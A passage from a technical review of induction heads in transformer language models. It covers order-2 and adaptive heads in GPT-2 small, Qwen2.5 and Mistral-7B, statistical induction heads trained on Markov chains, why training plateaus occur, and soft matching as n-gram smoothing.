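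The idea came from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. Many of the features correspond to a recognizable pattern. The group ranked the features by how much of each one came from a given head and read the top ten for both heads. The top features for head 5.1 tended to be active where two or more tokens matched.

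Ten features per head is a small sample, and people judged them by eye. But the group then ran four tests that didn't use sparse autoencoders at all:

- They generated sequences of random tokens with repeated runs of different lengths and measured the attention on the induction target. With a one-token match, 5.1 scored below 0.3 and 5.5 scored about 0.7. With longer matches, 5.1 jumped to over 0.7. The score of 5.5 rose too, but much less.
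- They found long matches in real text, of the form A B C … A B, and replaced A with a random token so that only B still matched. The average attention of 5.1 on C fell from 0.55 to 0.05. After the same change, 5.5 still gave it 0.43.
- They measured how much each head's output directly raises the logit of the correct token. For 5.1 this increased sharply once two tokens matched, while for 5.5 it stayed roughly constant.
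- They took a random sample of training text and looked at the places where a head put substantial attention on something other than the start marker. For 5.1 these were mostly long matches, and for 5.5 they were mostly one-token matches.

The second test is the most convincing. It uses text that could have appeared in the model's training data and changes a single token, leaving the target and the current token the same, so differences between common and rare words can't explain the result. The third test measures the output as well as the attention pattern, and shows that head 5.1 attends to the right position and helps to predict the token there.

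The standard induction score would hardly show this difference, because nearly all of its queries have a long match, and both heads exceed 0.7 on those queries.

Head 5.1 is therefore a good example of an induction head of order 2, though not an ideal one, since it still scores nearly 0.3 on one-token matches of random tokens. It is less clear whether a third matching token adds anything, since the main jump in score comes with the second. Kissane and colleagues also note a contrast with the two-layer model, where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported longer matching in both induction heads rather than a division of labor between them. Two heads in one small model aren't enough to tell how common such a division is.

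### Choosing between successors in Qwen2.5

Kissane and colleagues varied the length of a single match. Selecting among several successors of the same token is harder for a head, and longer matches should help most there. In his earlier paper on five induction heads of Qwen2.5, Saanum had asked whether the context just before a repeated token determines which of its successors a head attends to.

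In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences to test this. They put a few random tokens in several fixed orders, called chunks, such as *a b c*, *b c a* and *c b a*, then repeated the chunks in shuffled order. Here *c* is followed by *a* in the second chunk and by *b* in the third, so a head can't choose the right successor from *c* alone. The main experiment used four chunks of eight tokens, each repeated eight times, for a total of 256 tokens.

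The paper calls these sequences "2nd order", counting levels of nesting rather than the tokens a head must match. With four random orderings of eight tokens, a given pair of neighboring tokens has about a two-thirds chance of appearing in none of the other three chunks, and a given run of three has about a 95% chance. Once it is far enough into a chunk, a head of order 2 could therefore choose correctly in most cases, and a head of order 3 in nearly all.

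The "3rd order" sequences require much more context. They arrange chunks of four tokens into larger blocks, and heads count as correct only if they attend to the right successor at the boundary between chunks. Which chunk comes next depends on the block as well as the current chunk. An exact match would therefore have to cover all four tokens of the current chunk and at least one from the chunk before, which requires a head of order 5 or higher.

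The group used models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and compared only heads that had passed the standard test for induction heads. In all three models, some of these heads came to attend to successors from the right context as the sequence went on. The group calls these adaptive heads and found them in later layers. Static heads, which were in earlier layers, attended to successors from right and wrong contexts alike.

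The adaptive heads, which the paper describes as learning in context, could improve without any change to their matching rule. A head of order 3 with a fixed rule would also start badly and improve, because at the start there are no earlier copies of the right chunk to find. On the simpler sequences, static and adaptive heads could differ only in that static heads are order 1 and adaptive heads are order 2 or 3. The 3rd-order result is harder to explain this way, and suggests that some heads either match five or more tokens or receive a summary of the context from earlier layers.

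The models depend on these heads for the task. When the group set the output of all the induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse, though still better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. Since this experiment removed the static and adaptive heads together, it doesn't show how much the adaptive ones contribute on their own.

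### Where the extra context comes from

Saanum and colleagues also looked for the heads that supply this context. They trained linear probes to predict from a head's output whether the current chunk was of the same type as the one before it. On the simpler sequences, the probes were over 90% accurate for several heads. For the larger blocks, accuracy was lower but still well above chance, and the heads were in later layers. The group calls heads with high probe accuracy "context matching heads".

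Two example heads from the 1.5-billion-parameter model resemble parts of the theoretical circuits for n-gram induction. Head 13-4 (layer 13, head 4) always attends to the previous token, and head 14-8 attends to several previous tokens at once.

The group then removed head 13-4 and looked at head 14-3, an induction head in the next layer. On average over 84 random sequences with three possible contexts, 14-3 still attended mainly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost its ability to pick the ones from the right context. If 13-4 only delivered the previous token, and 14-3 relied on it for that, removing 13-4 should have disrupted induction altogether.

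We would expect this if previous-token heads work in series, with 13-4 passing on context that earlier heads had collected. Without 13-4, other heads could still provide the single token that ordinary induction needs. The experiment doesn't trace those other heads, but it shows that a head can lose the longer match and keep the one-token match.

Removing all heads with probe accuracy above 85% sharply worsened both the models' predictions and the induction heads' choice of context. Removing the same number of heads with low probe accuracy did much less damage. Repeating the main experiments on Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B gave very similar results. Adaptive heads therefore occur in more than one family of models, at least on artificial sequences.

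In one natural-language prompt, the writer visits San Antonio and sees the Alamo, then visits San Francisco and sees the Golden Gate Bridge. The prompt ends partway through a sentence saying that seeing the Alamo made them realize how much they liked "San". The adaptive head 19-3 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while the static head 2-3 attended to both about equally. The pattern held on average over 32 prompts, made from 16 sentences with the examples in both orders.

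But matching more tokens doesn't help with this prompt, because the final "San" comes after "liked" and neither of the earlier ones does. In most of the other prompts, the two candidates also match the recent tokens equally well, so a pure n-gram induction head would not favor either. The heads must have used other information, such as the earlier mention of the Alamo or the model's knowledge of where it is. These prompts show that some induction heads use context, but they aren't evidence that the heads match more tokens.

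### Lift in Mistral-7B

The largest set of measurements on ordinary text comes from *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026), which recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended while the model processed four novels from Project Gutenberg. The measurements covered 102,400 query positions across 100 windows of 2,048 tokens.

For each query and each earlier key, he counted how many tokens in a row matched, counting back from the current token at the query and the token just before the key. This number is the highest order for which the key is an induction target. Zero means the key isn't an induction target, and a key that follows a repeat of the last three tokens counts as 3.

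Oskin then computed a lift for each match length, which is the attention on such keys divided by the head's mean attention at the same distance. If a head gives an average of 0.001 to positions about 200 tokens back, but 0.005 to those that follow a one-token match, its lift for one-token matches is 5. Comparing positions at the same distance matters because many heads attend more to nearby tokens, whatever they are. He also left out positions that collect attention by default, such as the start marker and newlines, which together held about 60% of all attention.

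Over all heads, weighted by how much attention each one contributes, the lift was 1.71 for a one-token match, 3.80 for two tokens and 4.6 for three or more. He reports separate figures for 13 heads in layers 15 to 22. He had selected these because they attend to distant occurrences of the current word, and what followed those occurrences helps to forecast the model's next token:

| Head | Lift, 1 token | Lift, 2 tokens | Lift, 3 or more | Attention on induction targets | Attention on earlier occurrences |
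|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 heads | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 | | |
| L18H0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 | 51% | 1% |
| L18H2 | 15.9 | 79.7 | 86.1 | 31% | 1% |
| L20H6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 | 16% | 2% |
| L19H8 | 5.3 | 20.5 | 22.7 | 9% | 2% |
| L17H26 | 5.1 | 19.8 | 19.0 | 8% | 2% |
| L19H17 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 12.0 | 6% | 2% |
| L22H29 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 4% | 1% |
| L18H11 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3% | 2% |
| L15H21 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 3% | 29% |
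| L19H19 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 3% | 2% |
| L20H20 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3% | 5% |
| L17H27 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 3% | 9% |
| L20H23 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 2% | 18% |

L18H0 (head 0 of layer 18) is easily the strongest induction head in the table. Leaving out the default positions, over half of its attention goes to tokens that follow an earlier occurrence of the current token. L15H21 and L20H23 are among the 13 heads but aren't induction heads in the usual sense, because they attend mainly to the earlier occurrence itself, which is duplicate-token attention. Their lifts for that position also rise with match length, in L15H21 from 16.3 for one token to 100.0 for two.

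In all 13 heads, the lift is higher for a two-token match than for a one-token match, by a factor of about 2 to 8.5, with the largest increase in L18H0. Across the model, 107 heads have a lift of at least 3 for a one-token match. As the match gets longer, the lift grows by a factor of at least 1.5 in 101 of these heads, stays flat in five, and falls in one.

Matching a third token adds little. When the match lengthens from two tokens to three or more, the lift rises for seven of the 13 heads, falls for five and stays the same for one, and no rise is larger than 28%. Oskin compares his result to the rule in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, under which attention grows exponentially with the length of the match. Exponential growth would multiply the lift by the same factor at each step, but the pooled figures grow by a factor of 2.2 and then 1.2. This may be because a head that already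 gives most of its attention to two-token matches has little left to add.

### Common words and rare words

A more serious problem with reading these lifts as evidence of order is that the calculation corrects for distance but not for how common the current token is. Common tokens have many more one-token matches.

An ideal head of order 1, which matches only the current token and spreads its attention evenly over all its targets, can still give more attention on average to targets that match on two tokens than to those that match on one. In an example with words as tokens, "the" has occurred 40 times before, twice after the same word as now, so each of its 40 targets gets 0.025. "Havisham" has occurred once before, after "Miss", and now follows "Miss" again, so its single target gets 1. The 38 targets that match on one token therefore get 0.025 on average, while the three that match on two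 get (0.025 + 0.025 + 1) / 3 = 0.35, which is 14 times as much.

Novels contain many names and set phrases of this kind, so part of the rise from one token to two is probably due to the text rather than the heads. This may also be why nearly every head shows the rise. GPT-2 small and the Qwen models have induction heads that respond little to longer matches, and it would be surprising if Mistral-7B had almost no such heads.

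Word frequency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. On the same novels, L19H17 and L20H6 have fairly similar one-token lifts, 4.8 and 7.0, but their two-token lifts are 11.7 and 52.3. The heads might still differ in how strongly they respond to common words, and comparing targets for the same query would help to settle this. The lifts suggest that some heads in Mistral-7B match two tokens, but they are weaker evidence than the one-token change to real text in GPT-2 small. They also cover only one model and one kind of prose. Oskin didn't remove any heads, so the lifts measure attention and not its effect on predictions.

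### Occurrences with nothing else in common

The same novels also provide evidence that match length alone does not explain the heads' behavior. Oskin compared two methods that each choose an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. One chose the occurrence that his selected heads attended to, and the other chose the one with the longest run of matching tokens before it.

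He measured how much each method improved a simple word-based forecast of the model's top prediction. Choosing an occurrence by following the heads raised the forecast's agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points. Choosing by the longest match, or by any of three similar text-only methods, raised it by 0.83 to 0.96 points. The heads and the longest-match rule led to the same occurrence only about half the time.

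In roughly a tenth of cases, the two differed and the heads were correct. In 78% to 80% of these, the token just before the occurrence that the heads attended to differed from the token just before the query. For example, at "to pay the", the heads attended to "the" in an earlier "to tell the coach", which belongs to the same scene.

The percentage is less dramatic than it seems, because when the heads disagree with a rule that picks the longest match, they have usually picked a shorter one, and most earlier occurrences of a common word probably share no preceding token with the query. Oskin acknowledges that he selected cases with little overlap and didn't measure how common such occurrences are overall. Some of the disagreements may also be ties for the longest match, which the rule has to break arbitrarily.

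Oskin interprets the heads as giving more weight to a longer match when there is one and otherwise choosing by content. This would also fit the San Antonio prompt, where the recent tokens favor neither city. It would also mean a head's order may predict its attention well on random tokens, where there is no content to use, and less well on a novel.

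## Heads that count successors: transformers trained on Markov chains

A head's order determines which earlier positions are its induction targets, but not how the head divides its attention among them. A statistical induction head divides its attention evenly, so its output gives the frequency of each successor.

Most of what researchers know about these heads comes from small transformers trained on Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between a fixed set of states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A transition matrix lists these probabilities, with one row for each current state. If the row for state 2 is 0.7, 0.1, 0.2, the chain moves from state 2 to state 1 in 70% of cases, stays in state 2 in 10%, and moves to state 3 in 20%.

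### Estimating a chain from its own output

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers, with one head per layer, on sequences of length 100 from Markov chains with two or three states. Each sequence came from a new chain with its own random transition matrix, so memorizing a matrix did not help. To predict the next state, a model had to estimate the current state's transition probabilities from the earlier part of the sequence. Each training run took less than ten minutes on one laptop-class GPU.

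The best possible prediction depends on how the chains are drawn. The group drew each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible list of $k$ probabilities equally likely. Suppose state $i$ has had $N_i$ successors so far, and $c_{ij}$ of them were state $j$. Bayes' rule then gives another Dirichlet distribution over the row, and its mean is the estimate

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

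The formula treats every state as if it had already followed state $i$ once before the sequence began. With no observations it gives $1/k$ for each state, and with many it approaches the raw frequency $c_{ij}/N_i$. It isn't quite optimal in this task because it doesn't use the little information that the first state carries about the matrix. The first state carries this information because the group drew it according to how often the chain visits each state in the long run. The first version of the paper notes that the difference from the optimal prediction becomes negligible as the sequence gets longer.

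### The circuit

Edelman and colleagues prove that two layers with one head each can compute the raw frequencies. Their construction is the ordinary induction circuit, in which a match gets a large attention score and anything else gets 0.

This circuit counts successors without a dedicated counting component. All matches have the same score, so the softmax weights them equally, and the weighted sum of the attended states gives their frequencies. An induction head therefore outputs these frequencies by default, and needs an additional mechanism, such as a preference for recent positions, to favor one target over another. If there is no match, every score is 0 and the head attends evenly to all positions, which gives the overall frequencies of the states.

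Take the three-state sequence 2 1 2 3 2 1 2 1 3 2. The current state is 2, and the four earlier 2s were followed by 1, 3, 1 and 1. A statistical head of order 1 puts a quarter of its attention on each of these successors. Its output and some alternatives are:

| Prediction based on | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Frequencies of all states so far | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
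| Latest successor of 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All successors of 2 (ideal statistical head) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bayes estimate | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |

A score that credits only the successor of the most recent occurrence of state 2 would give the ideal statistical head 0.25. This score falls as a state occurs more often, even though the head's estimate improves.

The construction has a small edge effect. The first position has no previous state, so its first-layer head attends to itself, and the position looks as if it followed a copy of its own state. The example begins with a 2, so the first position would count as a fifth target and the output would be 0.6, 0.2, 0.2. A start marker would prevent this, and one extra target makes little difference in a sequence of 100 states.

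The ideal head's output also differs from the Bayes estimate. It gives state 2 no weight, and a model that assigned that state a probability of zero would incur an infinite loss whenever it came next. The final softmax avoids this by treating the output as logits and turning them into positive probabilities. The right logits would be the logarithms of the Bayes probabilities, which a linear readout of the frequencies can't produce exactly. Edelman and colleagues report that a linear approximation can still get close to the optimal loss. In the example, multiplying the frequencies by 2 before the softmax gives 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23.

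No single multiplier works for all counts, because the head's output doesn't reflect the total. The output is 0.75 for both three successors out of four and 30 out of 40, but the Bayes estimate rises from 0.57 to 0.72. Some of the smoothing can also come from the attention weights, if they give partial matches some weight, as *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* describes.

### Three phases of training

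During training the loss fell quickly, stayed almost flat for a long time, and then fell quickly again to near the optimum. Edelman and colleagues suspected that the models used a different strategy in each phase. They compared the models' predictions with three reference strategies: guessing uniformly, using the frequencies of all states so far, and using the Bayes estimate from transitions.

Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference prediction $q$ and a model's prediction $p$, it is

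$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_j q_j \log \frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. In the ten-state sequence above, the divergence from the Bayes estimate is 0.14 for a uniform guess and 0.009 for the doubled frequencies, using natural logarithms. The group measured it at the last position of each sequence.

At the start, the models' predictions were almost uniform. Their divergence from the state frequencies then dropped to nearly zero and stayed low throughout the plateau. When the loss fell a second time, this divergence rose and the divergence from the Bayes estimate dropped. The attention patterns changed at the same time. By the end, the first-layer head attended to the previous position, and the second-layer head attended to the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

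The phases came in the same order with all ten random seeds, and only the length of the plateau varied. Adding MLPs made the curves a little noisier but didn't change the overall pattern. One-layer models never learned more than the state frequencies, even with about eight times as much training, as expected if the last phase needs an induction head.

During the plateau, the model's loss matches that of the state-frequency strategy, but two predictors can have the same loss and make different predictions, so one has to compare the predictions directly. For the optimal predictor, however, *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) points out that, on sequences from the training distribution, the gap in expected loss between it and any model equals the average KL divergence between their predictions. A small gap at the end of training therefore means that the model's predictions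 are close to optimal.

The method works only where the reference strategies make different predictions. Random chains with many states visit them all about equally often, so predicting from state frequencies is nearly the same as guessing uniformly. With eight states, Edelman and colleagues had to use sequences of length 200 to see the state-frequency phase.

The group didn't remove any heads to test the mechanism. That matters less here than it would in a language model, because each layer has only one head and there are no MLPs, so little else in the model could be matching states. The predictions and attention patterns together are good evidence for a statistical induction head.

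### Does the simpler solution delay the better one?

The state-frequency phase might be a useful step towards the final solution, or it might hold the model back. Edelman and colleagues tested which with two types of chain. In a doubly stochastic chain, the columns of the transition matrix sum to one as well as the rows. Such a chain visits every state equally often in the long run, so predicting from state frequencies is no better than guessing uniformly. In what they call a unigram chain, all rows are the same, so the next state doesn't depend on the current one and state frequencies are enough to predict it.

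Some models trained only on doubly stochastic chains. Others trained on a mixture with 25% unigram chains, and for longer, so that both groups saw the same number of doubly stochastic sequences. The models trained on the mixture took longer to reach a low loss on the doubly stochastic chains, but the unigram chains led to a slightly lower final loss, according to the group's blog post, which shows the difference in speed for ten random seeds.

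The first version of the paper has a related experiment with two-state chains. The group gradually varied the training data from chains where state frequencies are useless to chains where they are optimal. Models learned to use transitions faster when state frequencies were less useful.

These experiments show that data which rewards the simpler solution can slow down learning, but they don't quite show that passing through the simpler solution causes the delay. The unigram chains also add training steps in which the previous state doesn't help predict the next one, and this could be enough to slow the model down. The group's theory suggests that unigram chains can also help. In a simplified model trained on both types of chain, almost all of the first gradient step, which starts to align the second layer, comes from the unigram chains.

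### Why the change is sudden

The simplified model has two sets of weights, both starting at zero. The matching weights represent the matching in the second layer, and the look-back weights represent how far back the first layer attends. In the first step of gradient descent, the matching weights begin to favor pairs of equal states, while the look-back weights get no gradient. In the second step, the look-back weights get a gradient, which is largest for the previous position. The first layer therefore can't start learning until the second layer is partly right.

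The analysis in the first version of the paper also predicts that the first layer should develop a bias towards looking back an odd number of positions, though only looking back one position is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in their transformers shortly before the final drop in loss.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives a more detailed account for chains with ten states. It reduces a two-layer transformer to a handful of parameters, two of which account for most of the change during training. $\delta$ sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the second layer attends to positions whose stored previous state matches the current one. The main benefit is proportional to the product $\beta\delta$, so while both are close to zero, increasing either one barely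 lowers the loss.

Two weak regularities in the data start the process. First, a random chain is slightly more likely to return to the state it has just left than that state's overall frequency would suggest, so training slightly favors attention to the previous state in the first layer. Second, before the first layer has specialized, it averages over everything up to a given position, and this average contains slightly more of the current state than usual at the positions of states that usually follow it. Training therefore slightly favors matching in the second layer.

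Near the plateau, both parameters should grow at a steady, slow rate, and more slowly for longer sequences. Once they reach about one, the softmax starts to produce clear peaks in attention, and the loss drops sharply.

Gibson and colleagues tested this by randomizing the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removes the first regularity. As the theory predicts, $\delta$ then grew quadratically with training time instead of linearly. The theory also predicts that the time to the drop grows roughly as $N/\log N$ for sequences of length $N$, when the model makes only one prediction per sequence. This held in the reduced model and in a transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent. More sophisticated optimizers and position encodings introduce effects that the theory doesn't capture.

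### Plateaus at every order

When each state depends on the two before it, training passes through one more phase, because a head of order 1 is now another partial solution. Edelman and colleagues found that two-layer models with a single first-layer head got no further than the order-1 solution. When the first layer had more heads, one learned to look one position back and another two back. The single-head models may just have needed more time, since Rajaraman and colleagues later got such models to work with longer training.

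Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, offer a reason for the plateaus. They study the two-layer circuit in which each first-layer head fetches one earlier token. Switching off the first-layer heads that look furthest back turns the circuit into a statistical head of lower order. They prove that the gradient of the expected loss is nearly zero at each of these lower-order solutions, so gradient descent moves away from them very slowly.

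The gradient is the average, over sequences, of the prediction error combined with the effect of a small change in the weights. At a lower-order solution, that effect depends only on the tokens the head already matches and on the chain itself. For any given values of these, the head's errors average to zero, because it already predicts the correct frequencies after those tokens. So no small change in the weights reduces the loss to first order, even though a better solution exists.

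With sequences of length $T$, the size of the gradient is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|p-\hat p\|^2 \;+\; T\sqrt{c}\,e^{-c}$$

where $c$ is the factor that scales the attention scores, $p$ is the true distribution after the matched tokens, and $\hat p$ is the head's estimate of it. The first term shrinks as sequences get longer and the estimates improve, and the second as the attention gets sharper. The gradient vanishes only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights, which is why Varre and colleagues call these solutions "near-stationary".

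Their experiment went through the same stages. They used order-2 data with five symbols, sequences of 32 tokens and two first-layer heads. During the first loss plateau, both heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens. During the second, both attended to the previous token, so one of them was redundant. Then one head switched to the token two positions back, and the loss dropped again.

However, the theorem doesn't explain why training goes through the orders one after another. Varre and colleagues show that solutions that match other subsets of the recent tokens, such as only the token two back, can also be near-stationary. The theorem also doesn't determine how long a model stays on a plateau or how it leaves.

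Chen et al. (2024) prove in *Unveiling Induction Heads* that training on higher-order chains ends in a generalized induction head. But Varre and colleagues note that this proof uses separate training stages and initial weights that already point different heads at different tokens, which removes the plateaus.

### The same predictions from a different circuit

Gibson and colleagues show that a model whose predictions match the Bayes estimate doesn't necessarily contain a statistical induction head. Unlike Edelman and colleagues, they fixed the number of training chains in advance, so that a model could also succeed by memorizing them. They compared the model's predictions with four reference strategies, which either memorize or generalize and use either state frequencies or transitions. Half the comparison used sequences from the training chains and half used sequences from new chains.

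With fewer than about 94 chains, the models memorized the chains. The second-layer head then attended broadly over the sequence and averaged information about neighboring pairs of states into one vector, which identified the chain. When the group moved this vector from one sequence into another, the model predicted the next state as if the second sequence came from the first one's chain. With more chains, a statistical induction head formed, but with up to an estimated 7,000 chains the models would eventually switch to memorizing if they trained for long enough.

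The averaging circuit can also generalize. When Gibson and colleagues forced the second layer to attend evenly to all positions, which rules out an induction head, models could still learn to predict new chains from their transitions. This required many training chains and vectors with roughly as many entries as the transition matrix (100 here). A two-layer transformer can therefore make nearly the same predictions as a statistical induction head without having one. So the group also measured how much the second layer attends to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, and counted an induction head as present only when this measure exceeded 0.45.

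Larger models can also do better than counting successors. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tasks, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of hidden states, and the two parts of the pair follow separate Markov chains. The assignment of symbols to pairs changes from one sequence to the next. Counting each symbol's successors separately still works, but it wastes data, because symbols that share a hidden state also share some of their behavior.

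They measured each predictor's excess loss, in bits per token, over a predictor that knows the true probabilities. After 1,024 tokens, the excess loss was 0.124 bits for the formula with $k = 16$ and 0.038 for the optimal predictor. Two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, slightly more than the counting formula. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost 0.040 in both runs, so they must have used some of the shared structure.

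When a token appears for the first time, it has no earlier successors to count. In another of these tasks, with 64 symbols, all rows of the transition matrix favor the same tokens, so what followed other tokens helps predict what follows a new one. Feder and Urbanke's transformer used this information to predict what follows a new token 0.79 bits better than a uniform guess. When the rows had no common preference, it did practically no better than a uniform guess.

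### Small alphabets and the standard induction score

The standard induction score is hard to apply to these models because it requires a random sequence of mostly different tokens. With three symbols, the longest sequence without a repeat has three tokens. Repeating it gives a prompt such as 1 2 3 1 2 3, in which the score averages only two attention weights. With two symbols, the score uses only one weight.

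On a longer sequence the score is misleadingly low. At position $t$ of a random sequence with $k$ symbols, the current symbol has had about $t/k$ successors, so an ideal statistical head gives each of them about $k/t$ of its attention. The standard score counts only one of these, the token at the corresponding place in the first copy. Averaged over the second copy, the result is roughly

$$\frac{k \ln 2}{s}$$

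For $s = 50$, this is 0.04 with three symbols and 0.03 with two, so an ideal statistical head would fall well below the usual cut-offs for language models. A head that attends only to the latest target would score practically zero, because the current symbol has almost certainly occurred again in the 49 positions between the two copies.

One could instead add up the attention on all the targets, which gives the ideal statistical head a score of 1. But in a random sequence with three symbols, about a third of all positions are targets, so a head that attends evenly to everything would get about 0.33, or 0.5 with two symbols. Any such score therefore needs a correction for chance matches. About a third of the targets in a random three-symbol sequence are also earlier occurrences of the current symbol, so a head with duplicate-token attention gets credit for induction too.

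A larger alphabet reduces these problems, but using it to build a sequence without repeats brings back the limitation of the standard test. A test can distinguish a head that counts successors from one that copies the latest one only if the sequence contains tokens with several different successors and the measurement shows how the head divides its attention among them.

Gibson and colleagues already compute a similar measure, an entropy-based estimate of how many positions a layer attends to. In the ten-state example, such an estimate would be 4 for the statistical head and 1 for a head that attends only to the latest successor, although both put all their attention on induction targets.

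## Heads that give partial matches partial weight

A head that counts successors has few examples to count at higher orders. An alphabet of five symbols has 25 possible pairs, so in a sequence of length 64 a given pair occurs only two or three times on average. There are 3,125 possible runs of five symbols, and most of them won't occur at all. A head that accepts only full matches therefore has to estimate the distribution of successors from a few examples or none.

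N-gram language models had the same problem long before transformers. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, give the example of "burnish the". If this pair never occurs in the training text, raw counts give "the" a probability of zero after "burnish", which is too low. Methods that correct such estimates are called smoothing. The simplest one adds a constant to every count, like the Bayes estimate for Markov chains, which adds one. But if neither pair has occurred, this makes "burnish thou" as likely as "burnish the", although "the" is far more common. Other methods avoid this by also using what followed shorter contexts.

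*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* shows that an induction head can use the start marker to add a constant to its counts. It can also give some weight to positions where only part of the recent context matches, which is called soft matching.

### The weight of a partial match

For a query at $t$, a soft-matching head of order $k$ gives the key at $j$ the score

$$s_j = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\, \mathbf{1}\big[x_{t-r+1} = x_{j-r}\big]$$

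The bracket equals 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. At $r=1$ it compares the current token with the token just before the key, and at $r=2$ it compares the previous token with the token two before the key. The number $\beta_r$ sets how much a match at that distance counts. After the softmax, each key has a weight proportional to $e^{s_j}$, and the predicted probability of a token $m$ is the total weight on positions that hold $m$:

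$$\hat P(m) = \frac{\sum_{j:\,x_j=m} e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The two-layer circuit with $k$ copying heads side by side can compute this exactly. Once the first layer has stored the $k$ preceding tokens at each position, the head in the second layer takes the dot product of each pair of tokens it compares. Each token is a vector with a single 1, so the product is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. The head multiplies each product by its $\beta_r$ and adds the results to get $s_j$. It then takes the weighted average of the tokens $x_j$ themselves, which is already a probability distribution.

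The proof uses a "disentangled" transformer, which has no MLPs and stores each head's output next to the existing vector instead of adding the two together. This makes the circuit easier to read but doesn't make the model more powerful than an ordinary attention-only transformer.

Suppose the sequence is C D B E C A B C D E B D A E A B, the order is 2 and both values of $\beta$ are 2. The last two tokens are A B, and 14 positions have two tokens before them. The third C comes after an earlier A B, so it matches on both tokens. Its score is 4, so its weight is $e^4 \approx 54.6$. Three positions match on one token and have a weight of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ each. Two of them come after a B, and the third comes after A E, so only the older token matches. The other ten match on neither token and have a weight of 1.

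The full match therefore gets 0.63 of the attention, the three half matches share 0.26 and the ten non-matches share 0.12 (the figures add up to 1.01 because of rounding). The head predicts C with probability 0.64, A and E with 0.11 each, D with 0.10 and B with 0.05. Exact counting would give C a probability of 1.

Other values of $\beta$ divide the attention differently:

| $\beta$ | One full match | Three half matches | Ten non-matches |
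|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

At $\beta = 0$ the head ignores the context and outputs the overall frequencies. A full match has $e^\beta$ times the weight of a match that lacks one token, so as $\beta$ grows, the full matches end up with all the attention, in equal shares, which is exact counting. If there is no full match, the attention goes to the best partial matches.

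The best value of $\beta$ depends on the length of the sequence, because a longer sequence contains more full matches and needs less help from partial ones. For chains in which every context has its own random probabilities, the paper derives an approximate value:

$$e^{\beta} \approx 1 + \frac{|V|}{\sqrt[k]{1+\alpha |V|^{k+1}/n}\;-\;1}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of symbols, $n$ is the number of earlier positions with $k$ tokens before them ($T-k-1$ in a sequence of $T$ tokens), and $\alpha$ is the constant that the best estimate adds to each count. With five symbols, order 2 and $\alpha=1$, this gives about 1.6 for 32 tokens, 2.0 for 64 and 4.4 for 1,024. The derivation is rough because it treats all contexts as equally common. But it suggests that in a language model, which predicts at every position, a head with a single fixed $\beta$ would match too strictly early in a text and too loosely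 later, unless another part of the model rescaled its scores.

### What a start marker adds

With a start marker, the head has one more key to attend to. Suppose this key always has the score $\kappa$, and that its value vector is neutral, with $1/|V|$ in every entry. The marker then adds $e^\kappa/|V|$ to the numerator of $\hat P(m)$ and $e^\kappa$ to the denominator. If $\kappa$ makes the marker worth as much as $\alpha|V|$ full matches, then for large $\beta$ the estimate becomes

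$$\hat P(m) = \frac{N(m)+\alpha}{N+\alpha|V|}$$

where $N$ is the number of full matches and $N(m)$ is the number of those with $m$ as the successor. The marker therefore acts as a supply of pseudo-counts, which are observations that the head adds to the real ones. In the 16-token example with $\alpha=1$, C gets 2/6 and every other symbol gets 1/6.

This also solves a problem with the statistical induction heads above, which give a successor the same output whether it followed three of four matches or 30 of 40. With three states, a marker weighted as three matches gets 3/7 of the attention after four matches but only 3/43 after 40. The head's output for the common successor therefore rises from 0.57 to 0.72, which equals the Bayes estimate in both cases.

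A head can therefore attend to the start marker even when it has found a match. With five symbols and one full match, a head that matches perfectly and adds one to each count gives its target only a sixth of its attention. Something similar should happen in language models even if the marker's value vector contributes almost nothing, as Oskin suggests for Mistral-7B. Each additional match shifts attention away from the marker, which strengthens the head's output.

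### Jelinek–Mercer smoothing and Katz back-off

Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes the next-token frequencies for contexts of every length, from the full context to no context, whereas Katz back-off uses only the longest context for which there is data.

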